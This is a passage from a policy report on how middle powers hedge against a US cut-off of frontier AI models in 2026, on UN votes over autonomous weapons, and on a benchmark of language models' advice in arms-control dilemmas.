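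For a few days at the end of June, a foreign ministry that had lost access to Fable 5 could not switch to OpenAI's newest model either, though it could use an older one, as the European Commission did with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Contracts with two American companies protect a government against the failure of either company, but much less against a decision by the American government.

### Did foreign pressure bring the models back?

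G7 leaders meeting in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026). He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down (Newsday, 2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen appealed to mutual interest and pointed to Europe's growing use of industrial AI (The National, 2026).

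The controls ended 13 days after the summit, but the way they ended suggests causes other than these serious arguments about lost sales, alternatives and mutual dependence. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had already written that the government hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and that the controls would then end, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. According to DW, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks. None of the published conditions mentions a foreign government.

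The order in which users regained access suggests even more strongly that allied pressure was not decisive. If it had been, at least one ally would probably have been among the first to regain access. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained Mythos 5 first, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The permission also covered their foreign employees, according to the text of the letter in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A foreigner working for an approved American firm could therefore use the model when an allied government's cyber agency could not.

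European governments also made a concession while their access was still blocked. The EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain grouping, in late June, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). They may have received a private promise in return, but nothing public suggests that they did.

Pressure inside the United States is a more likely influence. Americans had lost Fable 5 too, and members of Congress questioned the order's legal basis in an 18 June letter to the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Foreign customers probably helped indirectly, because Anthropic wanted their business back. They also benefited because the company could not tell them apart from Americans. If Anthropic and its competitors learn to verify nationality quickly, a future order could cut off foreigners while American users keep their access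 and have no reason to object.

After the US government withheld permission to export, Anthropic, an American company, promised it earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers and a significant amount of computing power. This is the clearest case of successful bargaining in the episode.

Foreign governments got access later, and it was more limited. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, ten weeks after the controls ended. This followed months of argument over the nature and scope of its access. It didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original model, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. At a meeting in Seoul in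 July, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for earlier warning of such actions, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

During the 19-day interruption, a ministry that could fall back on an open-weight model 90 percent as useful would have lost about two days' worth of benefit, compared with all 19 for a ministry with no fallback. On average, two days is a small loss in exchange for frontier performance, which supports renting with a backup. Governments worry more about losing the service during a crisis, when two days could matter more than the rest of the year and their interests are most likely to conflict with Washington's.

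### Starlink, satellite pictures and a bargain over Ukraine

The best-known earlier denial was a decision by a company, SpaceX. In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet near Crimea. According to Walter Isaacson, Elon Musk's biographer, the Ukrainians wrongly believed that they had Starlink coverage as far as Crimea, and Musk declined to extend it because he feared a wider war. Isaacson's 2023 biography had said that Musk ordered engineers to turn coverage off. Isaacson corrected this after Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that he had refused an emergency request to switch it on. Musk later added that American sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from providing service there without government approval.

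The corrected version is better supported, since the biographer and the subject agree on it. But it is hardly more reassuring for a customer, because Ukraine planned an attack around a service without knowing where the service stopped, and a foreign businessman made the final decision. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered an actual shutdown that month around Kherson, where Ukrainian troops lost communications during a counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The two incidents are often confused.

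Ukraine stayed with Starlink because nothing else worked as well. It got a stronger arrangement in 2023, when the Pentagon contracted with SpaceX for service in Ukraine. Poland also pays for many of the terminals, about $50 million a year according to its foreign minister. When the minister suggested in 2025 that Poland might look for another supplier, Musk replied that there was no substitute. A customer that pays reliably for years can still have little influence if both sides know it can't leave.

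In 2026 the White House asked the satellite company Planet Labs to withhold its pictures of Iran. The government had some leverage, because American imaging companies need federal licences that allow it to restrict what they distribute. Researchers and news organisations in countries that had no part in the war also lost access to the pictures. European governments could partly replace them with images from Airbus, whose best commercial satellites show details about 30 centimetres across, but no European company offers a comparable substitute for the best American AI models.

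In these cases the supplier wanted to stop a particular use and didn't ask the customer for anything. The United States did want something from Ukraine in March 2025, when the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing and the satellite company Maxar cut off Ukrainian users of a US government imagery service. On 11 March Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the administration said it would resume the aid and intelligence immediately. This is a public example of a supplier making a demand and getting what it asked for, which arms-sales records rarely show. The imagery was a small part of what Ukraine stood to lose, so the case doesn't show that withholding a digital service would have been enough.

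### Four approaches

The table lists the main commitments behind each country's strategy before the June order. Private companies made some of these commitments, so the figures do not measure government effort alone.

| Country | Strategy | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Host American data centres | $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States over ten years (March 2025) and a 5-gigawatt campus at home (May 2025) |
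| South Korea | Build national models and sell memory chips | A contest between five national model teams (August 2025) and plans for more than 260,000 Nvidia processors (October 2025) |
| France | Support a domestic developer | A €1.7 billion funding round for Mistral, including €1.3 billion from ASML (September 2025) |
| India | Use many suppliers and subsidise local models | About $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission over five years (March 2024) |
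| Singapore | Adapt open models and buy foreign services | S$70 million for a regional language model (December 2023) and more than S$1 billion for AI over five years (February 2024) |

#### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE first gave up a partner when G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The campus followed a year later and includes a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI and its partners, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE's investment pledge of $140 billion a year is hard to take literally because it would be about a quarter of the country's GDP.

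The UAE's clearest gain is access to chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. Few countries of ten million people could hope for as many. But at about 2 kilowatts each, those chips would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the planned campus's power capacity. The US government can approve the rest in instalments and attach conditions to each one, so the UAE becomes more dependent on the United States as its data centres grow.

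Hosting didn't protect the UAE from the June order, which applied to all destinations. Press reports don't name the UAE among the countries that gained access to Mythos Preview, though they leave at least two countries unidentified. According to Ya Libnan, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said that trusted and strategic partners should be included in the process instead of having controls imposed on them. His request implies that the UAE had no effective veto.

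Data centres are also vulnerable in war. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and another strike damaged one in Bahrain, according to the company. Cloud companies spread their services over several sites so that customers can keep working if one fails, but losing two at once removes much of that protection. Customers with copies of their systems in other countries could move their work there, but a government that requires its data to stay in the country for the sake of sovereignty may have nowhere to move it.

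Iran also attacked airports, ports and energy sites in the Gulf, and the UAE already hosted American forces, so it would probably have come under attack even without data centres. The strikes show that hosting can add targets in a country already at risk, but not that it brings war to a country otherwise at peace. The problem is worse because an attack drone costs about a millionth as much as a one-gigawatt data centre. One drone can't destroy a whole site, but it can damage cooling and power equipment that takes months to replace.

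In return, the UAE may receive more American protection, because American companies have so much property there. This is hard to separate from the protection it would get anyway as a long-standing military partner and oil exporter. Clearer evidence would be American air defences deployed specifically to guard the campus, or a security commitment that mentioned it.

#### South Korea

South Korea comes closer than almost any other middle power to controlling a chokepoint in the AI supply chain. SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. Because of this, Sam Altman of OpenAI went to Seoul in October 2025 to sign preliminary agreements for huge quantities of memory. The same month, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 processors to the government and to Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. Nvidia depends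 on Korean memory to make the processors Korea needs, so each has a reason to treat the other well.

The June order tested whether Seoul could also use that commercial bargaining power against Washington. Korean agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing when the order affected them. The government said it was assessing the situation and consulting the relevant ministries (Shin, 2026, *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership*). The Korea Times reported that experts urged the government to use the country's place in the chip supply chain as leverage. There is no public sign that it threatened to withhold memory chips.

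South Korea had good reasons not to impose an embargo. Doing so would have hurt its most important export industry and sent customers to Micron, the American company that makes most of the memory Korean companies don't. South Korea also relies on American troops for its defence. Its chipmakers need American permission to bring equipment into their factories in China, and since the end of 2024 American rules have restricted sales of Korean high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers.

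A model from South Korea's national programme, running on Korean computers, would have kept working through June whatever Washington ordered. The science ministry took independence seriously enough that in January 2026 it eliminated Naver's team, one of the favourites, from the programme's contest, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. But all the teams still train on American-designed processors, and none has a substitute for Mythos. The programme would therefore let South Korea continue ordinary work if it lost access to foreign models, but at a level well below the frontier.

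#### France and the European Union

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. Its largest benefit to French security comes from an agreement announced in January 2026, which lets the armed forces use its models on infrastructure that France controls, so no foreign supplier can cut off access or read the data. Many military tasks, such as summarising reports or searching technical manuals, don't need the best model available.

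Mistral has not given France AI systems that match the strongest American ones. Its €1.7 billion funding round would pay for about 18 days of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure at the late-2026 spending rate. Mistral also trains its models on Nvidia's chips. When Macron wanted Mythos in June, he had to ask for it. His promise of more money for French AI was a plan for the future, so it put little immediate pressure on Washington.

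Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the G7 that democracies should try to produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the best, according to Newsday. A second-best democratic model would have been useful in June only if it was outside American jurisdiction and good enough to replace Fable 5 for a few weeks. That is a much lower target than beating Anthropic, and Mistral's military customers may already think its models meet it for some of their work.

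The EU has relied more on its market and its institutions. It refused to negotiate over its technology laws and still obtained access to several American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). These are signs of some bargaining power, but it is less certain that the EU obtained access because of its market. American developers also have a commercial interest in showing that their models help defenders, and access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is limited to defensive use.

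Britain has no developer as prominent as France's Mistral, yet it received Mythos Preview in April, two months before France. Its AI Security Institute also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Anthropic could use Britain's skilled testers immediately, which may have helped Britain get access more than a national model would have, although its close intelligence ties with the United States could also explain the early access. The EU seems to be moving in the same direction. It is building a secure platform for testing advanced models, which is due by the end of 2026 and will cost far less than a gigafactory.

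#### India and Singapore

India buys from many suppliers and wants each of them to invest locally. In late 2025 Google announced $15 billion for a data-centre hub in Andhra Pradesh, Microsoft $17.5 billion across the country and Amazon $35 billion by 2030. All three want to reach one of the world's largest groups of AI users. India also subsidises computing power for its own developers through the IndiaAI Mission. Sarvam, the first company the mission chose to build a national model, presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. India joined Pax Silica the same month.

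The promised investments are about 54 times the mission's whole budget, which is strong evidence that India's market attracts American companies but weaker evidence that India can influence American policy. Indian organisations were among those offered Mythos Preview on 2 June, but ten days later the order on the newer models treated India like everyone else. The new data centres will belong to foreign companies and contain foreign chips. India could tax or regulate them, and could probably make a company regret leaving, but it could not keep a rented model running after the company switched it off.

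Singapore's much smaller market gives it less to offer as a customer, so it hedges through its technical choices. It belongs to Pax Silica and buys American cloud services, but its national programme has built versions of its regional language model on both Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Engineers who have adapted models from two countries can more easily switch to models from a third. During the June interruption, Singapore could have kept using its downloaded copies for translation and public services.

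Singapore still depends on other countries to release new open models, and its chips come from suppliers that follow American export rules. Using both American and Chinese technology may also become harder politically if Washington makes membership of Pax Silica conditional on avoiding Chinese models. So far Singapore appears to have faced no obvious penalty for using both, which is probably the best sign that a small state still has some freedom to choose.

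### What these cases can and cannot establish

The American order applied to every country. Hosting data centres did not win the UAE an exemption, and neither did South Korea's memory chips, France's national developer or India's market. None of these strategies therefore guarantees protection against an American cut-off, and anyone who recommends one for that purpose has to explain why the next order would be different.

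The same order is poor evidence for ranking the strategies because it made no distinction between allies. The later differences, such as Britain's early access and ENISA's long wait, involve only a few agencies and could have several causes. Each government also chose a strategy that suited what it already had. The UAE had money and energy, and South Korea had chip factories before anyone trained a frontier model. A country that copied their strategies without those assets should not expect the same results.

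Much of the evidence is also missing. Governments bargain in private, and a threat that worked might never become public, particularly if Washington did not want to encourage others. States that offered to host data centres or asked for Mythos, but received nothing, would attract little attention. None of these strategies has yet faced a long interruption. A 19-day interruption leaves a fallback model only slightly older, but a two-year one would leave it far behind the frontier.

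Outsiders could learn much more from a future order that exempted some countries, because they could check whether the exemptions went to hosts, chip suppliers, skilled testers or simply the closest military allies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme for early access to new models, whose workings are unclear to people outside the administration. If the White House extends the programme to foreign governments and publishes the list, that list will be the first real data on which of these strategies gets a country early access.

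## Evidence on restraint from votes, surveys and experiments

The UAE, South Korea, France, India and Singapore all tried to get more AI. Evidence about governments that want less of it comes mainly from the United Nations, where states have argued for years about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. States have not held comparable votes on frontier AI, so the UN record can't show whether a government would give up a national model or a subscription to an American one.

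### What a vote for limits commits a state to

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution urging negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

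Support has hardly changed since 2023, when a similar text won 164 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the United Nations. The full Assembly passed another by 166 to 3 in 2024, United Nations records show, and a third by 164 to 6 in December 2025. Small changes in these totals mean little. The 2025 text had won 156 votes in committee a few weeks earlier, but eight more states took part in the Assembly vote, so perhaps none changed sides.

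A government could support the 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons without giving up anything. The resolution encouraged states to hold further exchanges and asked negotiators to finish a draft "with a view to future negotiations". *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, calls it a modest approach.

Fewer governments take the more specific steps. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts the supporters of a draft text that the Netherlands developed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) lists the seven states that formally proposed negotiations. The estimate of how many governments want a treaty comes from LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів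 в ООН* (2026).

| What governments did in 2026 | How many |
|---|---|
| Voted for the October resolution | 163 |
| Favoured a new treaty at the November conference in Geneva | More than 100 |
| Accepted the draft text as a basis for negotiations, by September | More than 70 |
| Joined Brazil's September call for binding rules (Algeria made a separate one for African states) | 47 |
| Proposed opening negotiations in Geneva | 7 |

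The Geneva conference could act only if all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed. A government could therefore call for a treaty there knowing that Russia would block it. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The parties settled on two years, and the rules they produce may still be optional, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

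Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that treaty supporters can also force a negotiating conference, even if Russia objects, because the UN must convene one if 65 parties agree to a written proposal. Such a proposal would be much better evidence of commitment than 163 votes, because the governments behind it would then have to negotiate limits on themselves, probably without the main military powers.

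Some governments that vote for these resolutions also oppose a binding law. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey argued in Geneva for a non-binding agreement. Of these six, only Turkey had opposed or abstained on the 2025 resolution. France had joined about 50 states in October 2026 in calling human control over the use of force urgent. China and Iran, which had abstained on the October resolution, said they supported or were open to a new protocol. China supports a treaty "when conditions have matured", which lets it choose the date.

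Voluntary principles suit governments that make AI weapons. At the most recent summit on military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries endorsed a list of such principles. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not.

A vote against limits is also an unreliable guide to conduct. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Britain and France voted against, although both had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they evidently objected to something other than human control itself.

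### Unable to compete, or under threat?

States may support limits on autonomous weapons because they couldn't compete in them anyway, or resist limits because they face an enemy that makes abstaining dangerous. The table compares eight states, and the ratings in its middle columns are rough judgements.

| State | Can it make AI weapons in quantity? | Does it face a serious military threat? | Position |
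|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | No | No | Proposed negotiations in 2026 |
| Belgium | Partly | Some, with NATO's protection | Proposed negotiations in 2026 |
| Armenia | No | Yes | Co-sponsored the 2025 resolution |
| Burundi | No | Some | Voted against in 2025 |
| Poland | Partly | Yes | Abstained in 2024 and 2025 |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes, it is at war | Abstained in 2024, open to a protocol in 2026 |
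| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Opposed a binding law in 2026 |
| Turkey | Yes | Some | Abstained from 2023 to 2025, opposed a binding law in 2026 |

The ability to compete explains more of the opposition to a binding law, since all six states that argued against one in Geneva have large arms industries. Most of the 31 states that co-sponsored the resolution in 2025 were small, and Kiribati, Tonga and San Marino gave up nothing by joining. But Belgium, Brazil and Switzerland also co-sponsored it, and their engineers could build autonomous drones. Burundi voted no even though it has no large arms industry to protect. Some of these votes probably reflect alliances more than the ability to build weapons. Mali voted against in 2023, when Russian mercenaries were fighting on its government's side.

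The 2024 vote offers only ambiguous support for the threat explanation. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists 15 abstaining states, including Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. A year later only Poland was still abstaining, although Russia was no less dangerous. However, the 2024 resolution set up a new forum for talks that the 2025 resolution omitted, so some of these governments may have objected to the forum rather than to limits on weapons.

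Armenia is the hardest case for the explanation that threatened states resist limits because abstaining is most dangerous for them. It lost a war to Azerbaijan in 2020 in which drones did much of the damage, and Azerbaijan, which is richer, still has them. But a state that is losing an arms race has a lot to gain from a treaty that also binds its rival. A similar motive may explain Ukraine's openness to a protocol, although Ukraine makes millions of drones a year and would accept limits only on the most autonomous ones. A threatened state may therefore be less willing to disarm alone but more willing to disarm together with its enemy.

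The two explanations are also hard to separate because threatened states build arms industries. South Korea has both a dangerous neighbour and a large arms industry, so its position fits either explanation.

### What restraint has cost so far

Governments appear to have lost very little by supporting limits on autonomous weapons. No public evidence suggests that the United States or Russia punished the seven states that proposed negotiations, or that any of the seven cancelled a weapon because of its proposal. Because these states have given up almost nothing for restraint, nobody knows how much they would be willing to give up.

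Landmines are a better test, because many states destroyed their stocks under the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, began to withdraw from the convention because their governments had decided that going without mines was now too dangerous. All five had complied for years while the threat seemed distant, so a government's restraint in peacetime is a poor guide to what it will do when it expects an invasion. Yet in December 2025, 159 states voted for a resolution supporting the convention, and only Russia voted against it.

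Civilian AI law shows a similar gap between stated aims and obligations. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, 16 address at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on its findings. These governments may doubt that a foreign company would obey them, in which case weak laws would reflect weak bargaining power more than a lack of concern.

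### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

Amadori and colleagues, who consider allying with a superpower a desperate gamble, propose a treaty through which middle powers would try to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence. A separate system would verify that nobody was doing so. The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a government could sign without bearing the costs or provoking a superpower on its own.

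Members would then apply three kinds of pressure:

- **Trade restrictions.** They would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members.
- **Penalties that grow.** As an outsider crossed agreed red lines in AI research, members would move from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- **A claim of self-defence.** In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

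Members would agree the red lines and penalties in advance and act together, so that outsiders knew what to expect and couldn't retaliate against one member at a time. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow. Amadori and colleagues hope that one superpower would eventually join, leaving the other isolated if it continued.

The population threshold is harder to reach than the economic one. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates but only about 9 percent of the world's people. The EU and India alone would just meet both thresholds, with roughly 21 percent of GDP and 23 percent of population. Without India, the rich countries would need several states as large as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Both India and the EU joined the American-led Pax Silica in 2026, so they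 would have to turn against a new partner.

Once the treaty was in force, members that restricted American AI services would be imposing on themselves something like the cut-off that alarmed them in June 2026, with no fixed end. Each member would also be tempted to leave the restraint to others, because a government that quietly kept buying American AI would gain an advantage over its neighbours and still benefit if the treaty worked.

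Even a loyal coalition might act too slowly, because the superpowers could probably replace foreign chip suppliers within a few years. Amadori and colleagues also concede that complete isolation may not stop a government that thinks superintelligence is close. A rough calculation of our own shows why. Suppose isolation costs the United States 5 percent of its GDP, or about $1.5 trillion a year, and the government sees a 50 percent chance of winning a prize worth $10 trillion. Continuing is then worth $5 trillion on average, while isolation would cost $4.5 trillion over three years and $6 trillion over four. Sanctions that would deter a superpower expecting a long race could therefore fail if it expected a short one.

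Retaliation would fall unequally on members, even if they acted together. The United States could threaten to withdraw its troops from South Korea and Japan, while offering exemptions to members that left. The self-defence clause would not give members the means to attack a superpower's data centres or to survive the response. A superpower would also reject the claim that such an attack was self-defence, since the UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs". And a member could use the clause as a pretext for an attack.

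The closest precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which non-nuclear states created without the nuclear powers. By October 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had become parties, none of them with nuclear weapons. That December, 119 states voted for the resolution supporting it. The treaty has not made any nuclear state disarm. It has no trade penalties, so it doesn't test whether the pressure Amadori and colleagues propose would work. Most of its parties also gave up a weapon they had no plans to build, whereas parties to an AI treaty would have to give up services they already use.

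The treaty would also need to bind its members firmly. Judging by the formal models, a halt by the leaders would give states further behind a better chance of winning and so a stronger reason to race.

### What people tell pollsters

The most quoted polls on stopping superintelligence are American. Roussel and colleagues cite one in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop it until it had been shown to be safe and controllable. There is much less comparable evidence from middle powers.

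In January 2025 YouGov surveyed about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. About 60 percent supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87 percent wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. Respondents did not have to say whether Britain should still hold back if the United States and China did not, which is the choice a British government would face.

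In a much larger survey, Ipsos interviewed nearly 19,000 people online in 28 countries in late 2020 and early 2021 for the Stop Killer Robots campaign. It asked how they felt about the use in war of autonomous weapons, described as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. About 61 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour. Ipsos didn't mention an enemy that already had such weapons in the question. Online samples in poorer countries include too many educated city-dwellers, and the survey took place before the full-scale war in Ukraine.

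In an experiment published in 2016, Horowitz found that American adults were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. This is probably the most direct test of the threat explanation, because Horowitz could vary the threat and hold other things constant. But the participants were citizens of a superpower, and they did not have to pay for the weapons or risk a war.

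There is even less good polling on whether people want their government to build a national AI model. General questions about depending less on foreign technology tend to leave out the price. A more useful survey would ask people to choose between a domestic model at a stated cost in taxes, a better foreign model that another government could switch off, and a free model some months behind. Officials' opinions would matter more than the public's in most of these decisions, but they rarely answer such questions on the record.

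### War games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the future of AI in which teams act for governments and companies developing increasingly powerful systems. Its facilitators described 43 sessions in a 2024 paper and concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. They relied on their own observations and had no comparison group. The designers also wrote the rules that make racing dangerous, so a disastrous race in the game is weak evidence that a real one would end the same way. The game focuses mostly on the leading states and companies, so it offers little evidence of what a middle power would do.

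In a RAND wargame published in 2020, both sides' forces already included autonomous systems. The speed of these systems contributed to escalation that the players had not intended. This is a reason for governments to worry about owning such weapons, but the players did not have to decide whether to acquire them.

### Asking language models what a minister should do

In one scenario from *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), AI models choose for the defence minister of a mid-sized state that is negotiating with its main rival over autonomous weapons. The minister's laboratories already fly prototypes of drones that can kill without human approval. Both states must decide at the same time whether to accept verifiable limits or accelerate. If both accept limits, they keep rough military parity. If both accelerate, they enter a dangerous and expensive arms race. The minister's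 state does best if it accelerates while the rival accepts limits, and worst if the reverse happens, so the scenario is a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

The benchmark contains 1,535 scenarios of this general kind, covering elections and medicine as well as weapons. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 matched risks from an MIT database to six standard games, wrote a scenario for each match and filtered out the poor ones. Two people then checked a sample of 30 and agreed on the type of game in 26. Cobben and colleagues gave the scenarios to 15 models, which on average chose the action with the greatest combined benefit for both players 61 percent of the time.

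The table shows results for six models in two of the games. In the trust dilemma, which Cobben and colleagues call a stag hunt, a player does best to hold back if its rival does too.

| Model | Chose the jointly best action in prisoner's dilemmas | Chose it in trust dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
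| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

These results measure the advice that models give, not what governments do. A minister also has to consider generals, voters and allies, and can delay, buy weapons abroad or ask for a security guarantee, whereas the models could choose only between two actions. A low score also doesn't always mean that the advice was bad for the state receiving it. In a prisoner's dilemma, accelerating is better for the minister's state whatever the rival does, so Grok's advice matched the state's narrow interest.

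But narrow self-interest does not explain all the results. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated less often in trust dilemmas, where cooperating can be the player's best choice, than in prisoner's dilemmas, where it never is. A government that asked such a model about restraint might get an answer that depended more on how officials described the situation than on a consistent view of the government's interests. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may answer differently.

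Cobben and colleagues also changed the games in ways meant to encourage cooperation, such as adding a mediator. These changes raised the share of socially beneficial outcomes by up to 31 percent, and mediation worked best.

The large differences between models could matter if rival governments relied on different ones. Suppose one state followed Claude Opus 4.5 and its rival followed Grok 4.1 Fast in a series of prisoner's dilemmas. At the rates in the table, about 96 percent of the time the first state would hold back while the second accelerated, which is the worst of the four outcomes for the defence minister.
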